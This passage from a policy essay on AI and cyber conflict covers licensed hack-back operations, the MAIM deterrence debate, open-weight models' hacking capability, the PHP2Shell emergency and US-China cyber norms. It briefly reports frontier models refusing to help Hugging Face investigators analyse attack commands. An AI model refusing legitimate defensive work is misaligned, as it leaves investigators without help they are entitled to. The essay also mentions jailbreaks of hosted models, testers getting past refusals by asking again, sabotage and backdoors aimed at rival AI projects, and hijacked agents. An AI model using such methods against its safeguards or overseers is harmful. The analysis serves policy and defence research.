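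Officials vet the companies and review them at least once a year. They can also require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. The two directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to count as a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded its approved limits must stop and report it.

These controls are much stricter than letting victims hack back. The government decides on each operation and would have to answer for it. But the company has a commercial interest in finding targets for its clients, so the strength of the controls depends heavily on how often the directors refuse. The memorandum's examples of mistakes all involve Americans or computers in the United States. If a gang has hijacked a server belonging to a clinic in Brazil, the directors might not consider the harm to the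 clinic. Part of the framework for choosing targets is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check whether it covers such cases.

A bigger problem is how the memorandum treats groups with hidden ties to a government. Officials must assume a foreign group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This lets them act against ransomware gangs without waiting years for proof of who protects them. But if a gang turns out to work for Russian intelligence, an American company will have attacked a Russian state operation with Washington's written approval. People who favour national strength argue that deniable attacks make agreements hard to enforce, but such attacks also make it easy to strike back at the wrong target.

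The memorandum does not mention AI, though it tells the centre to automate parts of the programme where appropriate. If AI agents draft thousands of proposals, the two directors' written approval will be a weaker check.

#### Which safeguards the proposals include

Bearman (2026), in *AI-Cyber Operations*, argues that the United States can lead in this field only if government and industry create safeguards. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, proposes one such safeguard, in which governments agree in advance on when a company may act alone and limit it to narrow, reversible steps on systems it controls, such as suspending an agent or revoking its access. A public authority would have to approve anything beyond those limits and any operation on an adversary's or a third country's network.

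If criminals hijack a company's customer-service agent at night, the company could therefore shut the agent down within seconds, but it could not follow the criminals to a server in Turkey. Baldoni also wants investigators to establish whether someone ordered an agent to cause harm, or whether the agent malfunctioned, acted unexpectedly or was taken over by someone else. He considers the August memorandum consistent with his rule, but he describes only its provisions on surveillance, not those on disruption and destruction.

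The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (2026) recommends that the government conduct offensive campaigns against state-backed intrusions into critical infrastructure, and that companies help to disrupt criminals. This division of labour is sensible as long as officials can tell state-backed attackers from criminals. The Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) concentrates on defence, calling for agencies and AI companies to test models together against realistic attacks, and for energy, water, transport and health care to get the kind of AI defences that Project Glasswing demonstrated. These proposals resemble the international ones for joint testing but don't need any foreign government's consent.

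### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang extended the argument from strength to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. In their view, a country that had it alone could dominate all others, so rivals would sabotage any attempt to build it. If every power expects this, none will try to race ahead. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

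Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones hold. It assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Step | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Even superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon | 70% |
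| China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | China would not trust American promises to leave it alone | China may fear retaliation, or expect to catch up | 60% |
| The United States backs down | Its public would rather avoid a world war than dominate the world | It could continue in underground or scattered data centres | 60% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgement, but they illustrate why even a reader who finds each step more likely than not should doubt the whole prediction.

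The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the nuclear case in a formula. Suppose a country would gain V by destroying its rival's arsenal in a surprise attack. The attack requires an investment of I and succeeds with probability π, and if it fails, retaliation does damage D. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If I is 1, D is 100 and the attack has an even chance of success, the gain has to exceed 102. If the attack has one chance in ten, the gain has to exceed 910. Weapons that can survive a surprise attack, such as those on submarines, push π towards zero, so the gain needed to justify an attack grows without limit.

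In a race to build the most powerful AI, the loser may have no such way to retaliate, so waiting offers no safety. Supporters of MAIM accept this difference, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than retaliating afterwards, so it can work even if nobody finds out who carried out the sabotage.

#### Can a state see what its rival is building?

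Deterrence works only if each side can tell when the other is close to building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives four reasons to doubt that they can. First, chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms are not, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Second, progress may come too fast for spies to report it. Third, there are many laboratories to watch, in many places. Fourth, spying on a project to monitor it looks much like spying to copy it, and may itself provoke a crisis.

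Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack for no reason. It might also miss a real breakthrough and act too late. A government that expected its rival to make such a mistake would have a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They want states to reduce them through talks and inspections, and they think the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow inspectors in. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat works only if a state can already tell when to carry it out. He has a point about the first inspections, but the threat could still lead to later ones, since a government that had lost a project to sabotage might accept inspectors to protect the next.

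#### Would sabotage stop at sabotage?

MAIM's supporters imagine a state escalating in steps against a rival's AI project. It would begin with covert tampering, move to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres with missiles only as a last resort. The rival could stop the project at any step.

Cyberattacks may achieve too little for the ladder to work. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can return to an earlier one. Abecassis also points to Stuxnet, a worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to hack, only the threat of missiles will remain.

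Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is still useful, since it forces the rival to spend money on protection and gives both sides time to negotiate. They also answer an objection from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who argue that a state may as well continue its programme because it would lose as much by stopping as by being sabotaged. That objection seems too strong, because a state that gives up only its most dangerous research keeps its data centres and ordinary AI services, while one that is bombed may lose those too.

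#### Where is the line?

Hendrycks proposes to draw the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without people. He and Khoja expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Abecassis fears that it could take much less time, and that states would approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this automation may already have begun, because AI agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies.

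Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested what they mean. But a vague threat is less likely to work against fully automated AI research, because nobody outside a laboratory may notice when its last human researcher stops making decisions, whereas everyone would notice if the American power grid went down.

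### Should data centres be protected or left open to attack?

For MAIM to work, AI projects have to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a regime is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. According to Delaney, anyone who wants MAIM to succeed should build data centres far from towns, so that an attack kills fewer people, and should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity.

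That conflicts with the proposals for protecting AI systems. A weakness that lets Chinese intelligence watch a training run may also let it copy the weights, and criminals may find the weakness too. Sabotaging a rival's model by planting a backdoor would go against the UN norm on harmful hidden functions.

If states agreed that the norm on critical infrastructure protects data centres, MAIM would depend on operations that the norm forbids. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, and argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war. That would be a large change in the law, because the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that training a model is one.

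States could also use deterrence to protect AI from sabotage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares MAIM with a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, under which states would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure. A state could try to combine the two by protecting all data centres except those that train the most advanced models. But the same data centre may train a model and store hospital records, and a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep them together.

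### Error and imitation

Critics of relying on strength worry that secret operations will cause wars by mistake. Rendall and colleagues describe a crisis in which one side has secretly broken into the other's systems. Both sides may then expect to win a war, so neither has a reason to back down. AI agents increase the danger because they act quickly and may do things their operators did not intend. A lead can also frighten a rival into acting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that an adversary might risk nuclear war to avoid losing its sovereignty.

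Other countries may also imitate the United States. If Washington can license companies to break into foreign servers in pursuit of criminals, Beijing can do the same and decide for itself who is a criminal, perhaps including Taiwanese activists. Supporters of the American programme can reply that China already hires private hackers and would not stop if the United States did. That is a fair point about China, but dozens of other governments have not decided whether to let companies do this, and the American example makes it easier for them to allow it.

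Countries can also build strength without threatening anyone. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare for advanced AI, whoever builds it first, by making its own AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The United States would neither race nor try to slow others down. Resilience fits the case for national strength best because it does not depend on a rival's honesty, on knowing who attacked, or on judging how advanced a foreign project is.

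Relying on national strength requires people to do the work, and in this respect American policy is weaker than its language suggests. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* warns that staff losses at CISA, and delays to a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report incidents, could weaken basic defences. By April the administration had not explained in detail how CISA would do its part with so little capacity, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*.

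## Do sharing and restriction give defenders enough time?

Supporters of restriction want defenders to have the best AI models before attackers do, while supporters of sharing want defenders to hear about a weakness before attackers can use it. Both approaches depend on the head start being longer than the time defenders take to patch. An agency that is short of staff patches slowly, so a head start is worth little to it.

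With restriction, defenders who have a better model need time to find flaws (F), to write and release fixes (R), and to install them (I). Attackers catch up after a time L, when they get an equally good model that nobody can monitor or switch off. Restriction gives a system's owner enough time if

F + R + I < L

For sharing, let D be the time a defender takes to act on a report, and A the time attackers take to turn the same information into a working attack. Sharing helps if

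D < A

The inequalities are linked because a published patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, as Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in the speech *Agents of change*. Attackers don't need a better model to exploit the flaw. A hospital can therefore have months left under the first inequality and still run out of time under the second within days of a patch's release.

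### How far behind attackers are

Open-weight models are the best public guide to L because anyone can run them without supervision. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November, in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI gives the simulation result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

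Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again. Open models were also cheaper to use. One run at a simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but an attacker can afford many failed runs at that price.

A later test suggests the gap is bigger on the hardest work. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, measuring how close a model could get to a working exploit. Leading American models averaged about 76 per cent. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model so far but scored far below them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

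This favours restriction. AISI had warned that its July figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the gap of 4 to 7 months had held, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 evidently did not match Mythos Preview. Newer open models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller or larger than the July figure.

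L is also shorter for some attackers than for others. An intelligence service might steal a model's weights or have an unreleased model of its own, and a criminal might jailbreak a hosted one. The Chinese spies who used Claude Code in 2025, for example, did not wait for an open-weight model.

#### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

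At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the tasks that models can manage become almost six times as long in a year. A lag of 4 to 7 months would mean that open models can manage tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can. That gives defenders a useful but not enormous lead. Any flaws still unpatched when it runs out will be exposed to much stronger attackers than they were a year earlier.

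These estimates have wide margins of error. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer show how good the best models are. To keep results comparable over time, AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which makes newer models look weaker than they are.

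The simulated networks are harder. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). But in these simulations the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it. AISI has not yet measured how much a competent defender would slow these models.

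On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented. Eight days later Breeden repeated the message to central bankers and, citing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, said the open models lag by four to eight months.

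The warning is a judgement by people who see secret intelligence, and it fits AISI's figures. It is a good argument for patching faster. It is less helpful in deciding whether governments should restrict models, because a window of a few months could be worth protecting or too short to matter.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The case shows how long each step can take.

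#### From a harmless bug to an emergency

An outside audit found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP limits how much memory each request can use. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). At the time of the audit, nobody knew how to use this flaw to run code.

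The developers couldn't agree on a fix. Some options might have broken existing websites or required changes to many third-party extensions. The security team works by consensus, and few people understood that part of the program, so work on the fix stopped and restarted for months (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to help pay for its security (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

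Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that in 2026 researchers at the company Calif used AI to build working exploits from bugs that people had thought unusable. The foundation says the first serious alarm came in August, after AI companies had reviewed the code. Defenders were the first to discover that AI had made an old bug dangerous.

They then needed until 21 October to release the fixes. A week before the release, security team member Daubois (2026) explained in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. AI can produce reports much faster than such a group can check them.

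#### The leak

An embargo required the people who knew about the flaws to keep quiet until the release at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. The day before, PHP's developers told the public to prepare for two critical fixes. They gave no details and reserved the right to release the fixes early if any details became public, according to Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*.

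Details came out despite the embargo. The PHP Foundation says that Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, broke the embargo before the patches were ready for everyone (Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of exploits justified shipping the fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and called the early release the wrong decision. Separately, a forum user admitted to revealing the news without knowing about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

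Amazon's records complicate the dispute. Amazon runs decoy servers, or honeypots, to attract and study attackers. One honeypot recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release, and Amazon does not know how the attacker had learned of them. On release day, Amazon found several exploits, the earliest from about 02:00 UTC, twelve hours before the patches came out. Amazon cautioned that the attempts might not have worked on real systems, according to *PHP2Shell*, a blog post that collects statements as they appeared (Tsai, 2026).

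So at least one attacker probably knew something before Chainguard acted publicly. That gives Lorenc's argument some support but doesn't settle it, because shipping a fix early protects one company's customers while letting attackers study the fix before everyone else can install it.

#### Patches, closed websites and attacks

On 21 October companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline until they could patch them. DreamHost, a large hosting company, soon updated its entire network. Other operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix, and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). With a good bill of materials, they would have known within minutes whether they used PHP.

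Attackers began mass activity shortly after the patches came out, while many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP (Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). On 24 October an attacker ran code on a decoy server belonging to a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity. The title of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests that there were still no reports of mass exploitation by 26 October.

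Three days later, the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers began with about 19,000 internet-accessible firewalls, narrowed these to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran suitable versions, and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On most of the 24, they only left a way back in. On two that seemed to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, they also collected passwords and a map of the internal network.

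Greig adds that the attackers had written an exploit for that particular firewall and combined it with a flaw in Linux. Dream found traces of Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi. This is evidence against relying on restriction alone, because these tools were publicly available and the attackers needed only two or three days after the patch. The firewall owners were also worse off than DreamHost, since they probably had to wait for the firewall's maker to include the fix in an update.

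Someone published another serious PHP flaw two days after the October release, and the developers were still preparing the fix on 19 November, nearly four weeks later (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That day they fixed seven critical flaws, including one that the October fix had only partly addressed, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

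#### Speed or luck?

Whittaker thinks defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Supporters of sharing can point to the big hosting companies, which patched quickly because they had been warned to prepare.

But the exploit was hard to use. Steve Bagley, a computer scientist, explained that an attacker has to hit the same "slot" on the server each time, which works on a quiet test machine but rarely on a busy website, where every visitor's request changes the order. The security firm Wiz saw few attempts and no public exploit that worked on any target, although some of its partners had private exploits that worked on several kinds of target.

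Bagley's explanation probably accounts for much of the good outcome. It fits the firewall campaign, in which the attackers had to adapt their exploit to one product. To tell how much speed helped and how much was luck, researchers would need to know what share of vulnerable servers had been patched each day after 21 October, and compare attacks on patched and unpatched servers. Without that data, the PHP case is better evidence of how long each step takes than of whether sharing worked.

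### How long patching takes

Most organisations get software through a supplier, which adds a delay. PHP's developers fixed an earlier group of flaws on 7 May 2026 (Falcon Internet, *PHP Just Patched Every Supported Branch at Once. Here's Why That Matters*, 2026). Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:33449* (2026), which delivered fixes for them to some of its business customers, is dated 1 July, 55 days later. Red Hat maintains several versions of PHP, and users of other versions may have got the fixes sooner.

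Then the customer has to install the update. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices such as firewalls and had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of them. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals through a flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier.

Organisations can patch faster when they are required to. The US government gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch PHP2Shell, eight days after the release. But rushing a patch is also risky. Breeden cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted businesses in 2024. For a bank that must keep payments running, it may be sensible to test a patch for a week, even while attackers are active.

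### A cloud service, a hospital and a power plant

We can use these figures to work through the first inequality for three kinds of system. Suppose a restricted model takes 30 days to find a flaw in a widely used component, a reasonable assumption given how quickly Mythos Preview found flaws. Suppose also that the fix takes 80 days, about as long as PHP's developers needed if the alarm came at the start of August.

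A cloud company runs the component itself and can install the fix within a day or so. A hospital uses a device that contains the component, so it waits 55 days for the supplier's update and then takes 32 days to install it. A power plant waits just as long for the supplier but can update its controllers only during a planned shutdown. American nuclear reactors usually shut down to refuel every 18 to 24 months. With 18 months between shutdowns, the average wait for the next one is about 270 days.

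| Days needed | Cloud service | Hospital | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Write and release the fix | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait for the supplier's version | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Install it | 1 | 32 | 270 |
| Total | 111 | 197 | 435 |
| Time until attackers have equal tools | 120 to 210 | 120 to 210 | 120 to 210 |
| Enough time? | Yes, just | Only if attackers are slow to catch up | No |

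The totals are rough. A simple fix might take a week instead of 80 days, which would leave the hospital much better off. Counting from the 2024 audit would stretch that time to about two years, and all three would fail. The differences between the columns are more reliable, because they depend on who controls the software and when the owner can turn the machine off. Restriction most helps organisations that are already good at patching.

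The second inequality is harder for the hospital to satisfy. Once the fix is public, attackers may need only two to four days to exploit the flaw, judging by the firewall campaign and the attacks on BeyondTrust's software. The cloud service takes one day to install the fix, the hospital 87 and the plant 325. Restricting the best models does not help here, because attackers can study the patch with models they already have.

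Attackers use only a tiny fraction of published flaws, so they won't necessarily break into every hospital. Defenders can also act on a report without patching. A hospital can take its appointment website offline the same afternoon, as hundreds of organisations did in October, although it can't do that with patient records. A plant can keep its controllers on a separate network, and its engineers can use a specific warning to decide which connections to cut first. So sharing can help organisations that patch slowly more than restriction does, provided the report includes ways to limit the danger without a patch.

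Sometimes the only way to block an attack is to update the software. During the PHP emergency, people shared settings that were supposed to block the attack. When someone asked about one of these, a PHP developer replied that the only remedy was to update. An industrial plant that can't update has to disconnect the machine or accept the risk.

### What happened to the flaws that restricted models found

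Supporters of restriction can point to the flaws that Mythos Preview found while few people had access to it. Firefox is probably the best case. Its maker can release a fix within weeks, and most copies update automatically, so both F + R + I and D are short.

But the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how many owners are safer. To measure that, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws have fixes, how long the fixes took, and how many machines have them installed. The hashes that Anthropic published will help with the timing, because outsiders can count the days from a hash's publication to the fix. Installations are harder to count, because hospitals and power plants rarely publish what software they run.

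Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview from April, but the PHP flaws caused no serious alarm until August, and the fixes came more than six months after the model's announcement. By then most of the 4 to 7 months had passed. A model can find flaws in one program within days, but somebody has to choose which of many thousands of programs to check, and maintainers have to deal with the results. Companies that want to use a head start well would therefore benefit from paying for maintainers as well as for access to models.

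Breeden also wants firms to prepare for attacks they fail to prevent. Banks might need to be able to take over one another's basic services during an attack, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022, or to rebuild their main systems quickly on empty machines. She raised these as questions rather than firm proposals, and both would be expensive. But a flaw is less dangerous to a hospital or bank that can restore its systems in a day, even if attackers find it first.

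## Do states keep cyber norms, and can breaches be traced?

Patches and backups limit the damage from cyberattacks. Supporters of cyber norms hope to make some attacks rarer, which depends on whether governments keep the norms and whether others can tell when they don't. Both are hard to measure because governments hack in secret. The best evidence comes from a 2015 agreement in which the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking.

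### What the two presidents promised

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. By the summer of 2015 President Obama was reportedly ready to impose sanctions on Chinese officials and state-owned companies. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, the sanctions would have overshadowed President Xi's visit to Washington that September, so Beijing sent a senior official to negotiate.

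On 25 September the presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give companies a competitive advantage. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), each side would also answer the other's requests for help with investigations, ministers would review the answers twice a year, and a hotline would deal with disputes about them. Both governments also welcomed the UN expert report from two months earlier, which contained the 11 norms.

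The agreement still allowed most spying. For example, a Chinese agency could steal the plans of an American fighter for the Chinese air force without breaking it. Obama said at the press conference that the United States did not spy for commercial gain anyway, according to the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). By that account, only China had to change its behaviour to keep the promise.

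### FireEye's count

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the American security company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, the company found 262 network break-ins by these groups. Of the networks, 182 belonged to American organisations and the rest were in 25 other countries.

FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the number of intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Monthly figures this high would add up to far more than the total of 262, so FireEye evidently counted a long intrusion again in every month it lasted. Some of the fall may therefore have come from companies removing intruders sooner.

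FireEye also saw only part of the activity, mainly on its customers' networks, and one specialist told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to establish a rise or a decline. Still, the fall in visible intrusions was probably real. FireEye had no commercial reason to invent it. The company cut its revenue forecast for 2016 by about 9 per cent, partly because attacks had become quicker to clean up, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. A senior Justice Department official also confirmed FireEye's findings, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*.

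### Why the intrusions fell

The fall is harder to credit to the agreement, because FireEye found that intrusions began declining in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents met. They dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity.

American pressure is one possible cause of the decline, which started soon after the charges against the five officers, the first of their kind. Another is Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, which brought its hackers under tighter central control. The Strategist suggests that some of the earlier theft may have been moonlighting or corruption by army units, which Xi's anti-corruption campaign later targeted. If so, some of the hacking would have stopped even without American pressure.

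Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may have shifted hacking from the army, whose intrusions were easy to detect, to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. In that case, the number of intrusions FireEye detected would have fallen more than the actual total. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* also reports doubts that purely commercial theft was ever a priority for China's central government.

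Comparing countries would help separate these causes. If intrusions had fallen in the United States but not in countries without a similar agreement, diplomacy would look more important. FireEye's monthly count combines all countries, so it can't show this. Segal and Laskai write that Chinese attacks increased elsewhere in 2015, especially in Southeast Asia, which suggests that Beijing was choosing its targets with diplomacy in mind. The threat of sanctions and Xi's reforms probably both mattered, and the agreement confirmed a change already under way.

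### Was China still keeping its promise in 2018?

Three years later, American officials and experts disagreed about whether China had broken the agreement. In April 2018 CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found fairly limited evidence of intrusions that clearly violated it. The US trade representative, making the case for tariffs that spring, said China had violated it. Mitchell's *CSIS' Lewis* (2018) reported that in July James Lewis, a specialist at a Washington research institute, said most people thought the agreement was holding. The State Department said only that it was monitoring China's compliance. By November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying that China had gone "well beyond the bounds".

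More hacking probably accounts for some of the change in tone. Security companies had reported new attacks on American firms over the previous year, and the trade war gave Beijing less reason to hold back. But the wording of the agreement also made breaches hard to prove. CNAS thinks the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to use hackers it could disown. Whether a theft broke the agreement also depended on the motive. FireEye describes groups that went after navigation technology, which both airlines and armed forces can use. An investigator would have to know who received the files to tell whether taking them was a breach.

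Model weights raise the same problem. If Chinese intelligence copied an American company's weights, it could say it wanted them for defence, even if a Chinese company later used them in a product. A rule against causing a particular kind of harm, such as shutting down a hospital, is easier to apply because investigators can see the result.

### Spying, sabotage and the cases between them

The UN norms contain little about spying and much more about damage to critical infrastructure. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* calls cyberespionage a grey area that states don't treat as an offensive action unless it crosses a threshold, such as interfering with critical infrastructure. Three well-known operations fall on different sides of that threshold.

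| Operation | Accused state | What the hackers did | How the UN norms apply | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Spread a destructive program through Ukrainian accounting software, wiping computers worldwide and causing about $10 billion of damage | Damage, including to critical services | Seven states blamed Russia in February 2018, and the United States and the EU later imposed sanctions |
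| Volt Typhoon, public since 2023 | China | Kept hidden access to American power, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases for at least five years | Disputed, because the hackers have done no known damage | American and allied agencies published warnings and technical advice |
| Salt Typhoon, public since 2024 | China | Took call records and some private communications from phone companies | Mostly spying, which the norms don't plainly forbid | The United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company in January 2025 |

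Volt Typhoon is the hardest to classify. American agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt essential services in a crisis, since targets such as water companies hold little information worth stealing. China denies responsibility, but American officials reportedly took remarks by Chinese diplomats at a private meeting in December 2024 as an indirect admission. The norm on critical infrastructure covers damage and impairment, and the access alone had caused neither. States could agree that secretly keeping access to a power grid's controls already impairs the grid, because the operator can no longer rely on those controls. Many would hesitate, since their own agencies may want such access.

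Russia's record is worse. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut power to around 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and NotPetya.

These cases show that powerful states sometimes ignore the norms. We can't learn from them how often states keep the norms, because nobody outside a government knows which attacks it considered and rejected. A government may also hold back for reasons unrelated to a norm. For example, it might spare a foreign hospital because attacking it would bring no benefit.

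### From a hacked computer to an accusation

To blame a state, investigators have to connect a hacked computer to the people who broke into it, and those people to whoever gave the order. This process, called attribution, can take months.

Investigators begin with technical traces. FireEye's analysts look at an operation's scale and skill, and at whether its tools match those from earlier attacks. They also look for slips, such as a language setting left in a program or the hours when the hackers are active, and consider who would want the stolen data. No single clue proves who was responsible, and hackers can fake some of them. According to American prosecutors, the Russian officers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics tried to make their attack look North Korean.

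AI makes several of these clues less useful. An agent can work at any hour and write new code for every victim, with comments in any language. Two unrelated groups may leave similar traces because they use the same model. AI can also leave new clues, such as the invented severity score in the exploit that Google's analysts found in May 2026.

Investigators can also use AI, but some models may not do the analysis they need. After an attack in July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. The frontier models it tried refused to analyse the attack commands because of their safety filters, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

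Technical traces often lead to a hacking group without revealing which official it works for, so governments also use secret intelligence, such as intercepted messages and reports from informants. Dutch intelligence reportedly got inside a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and watched its members through a security camera.

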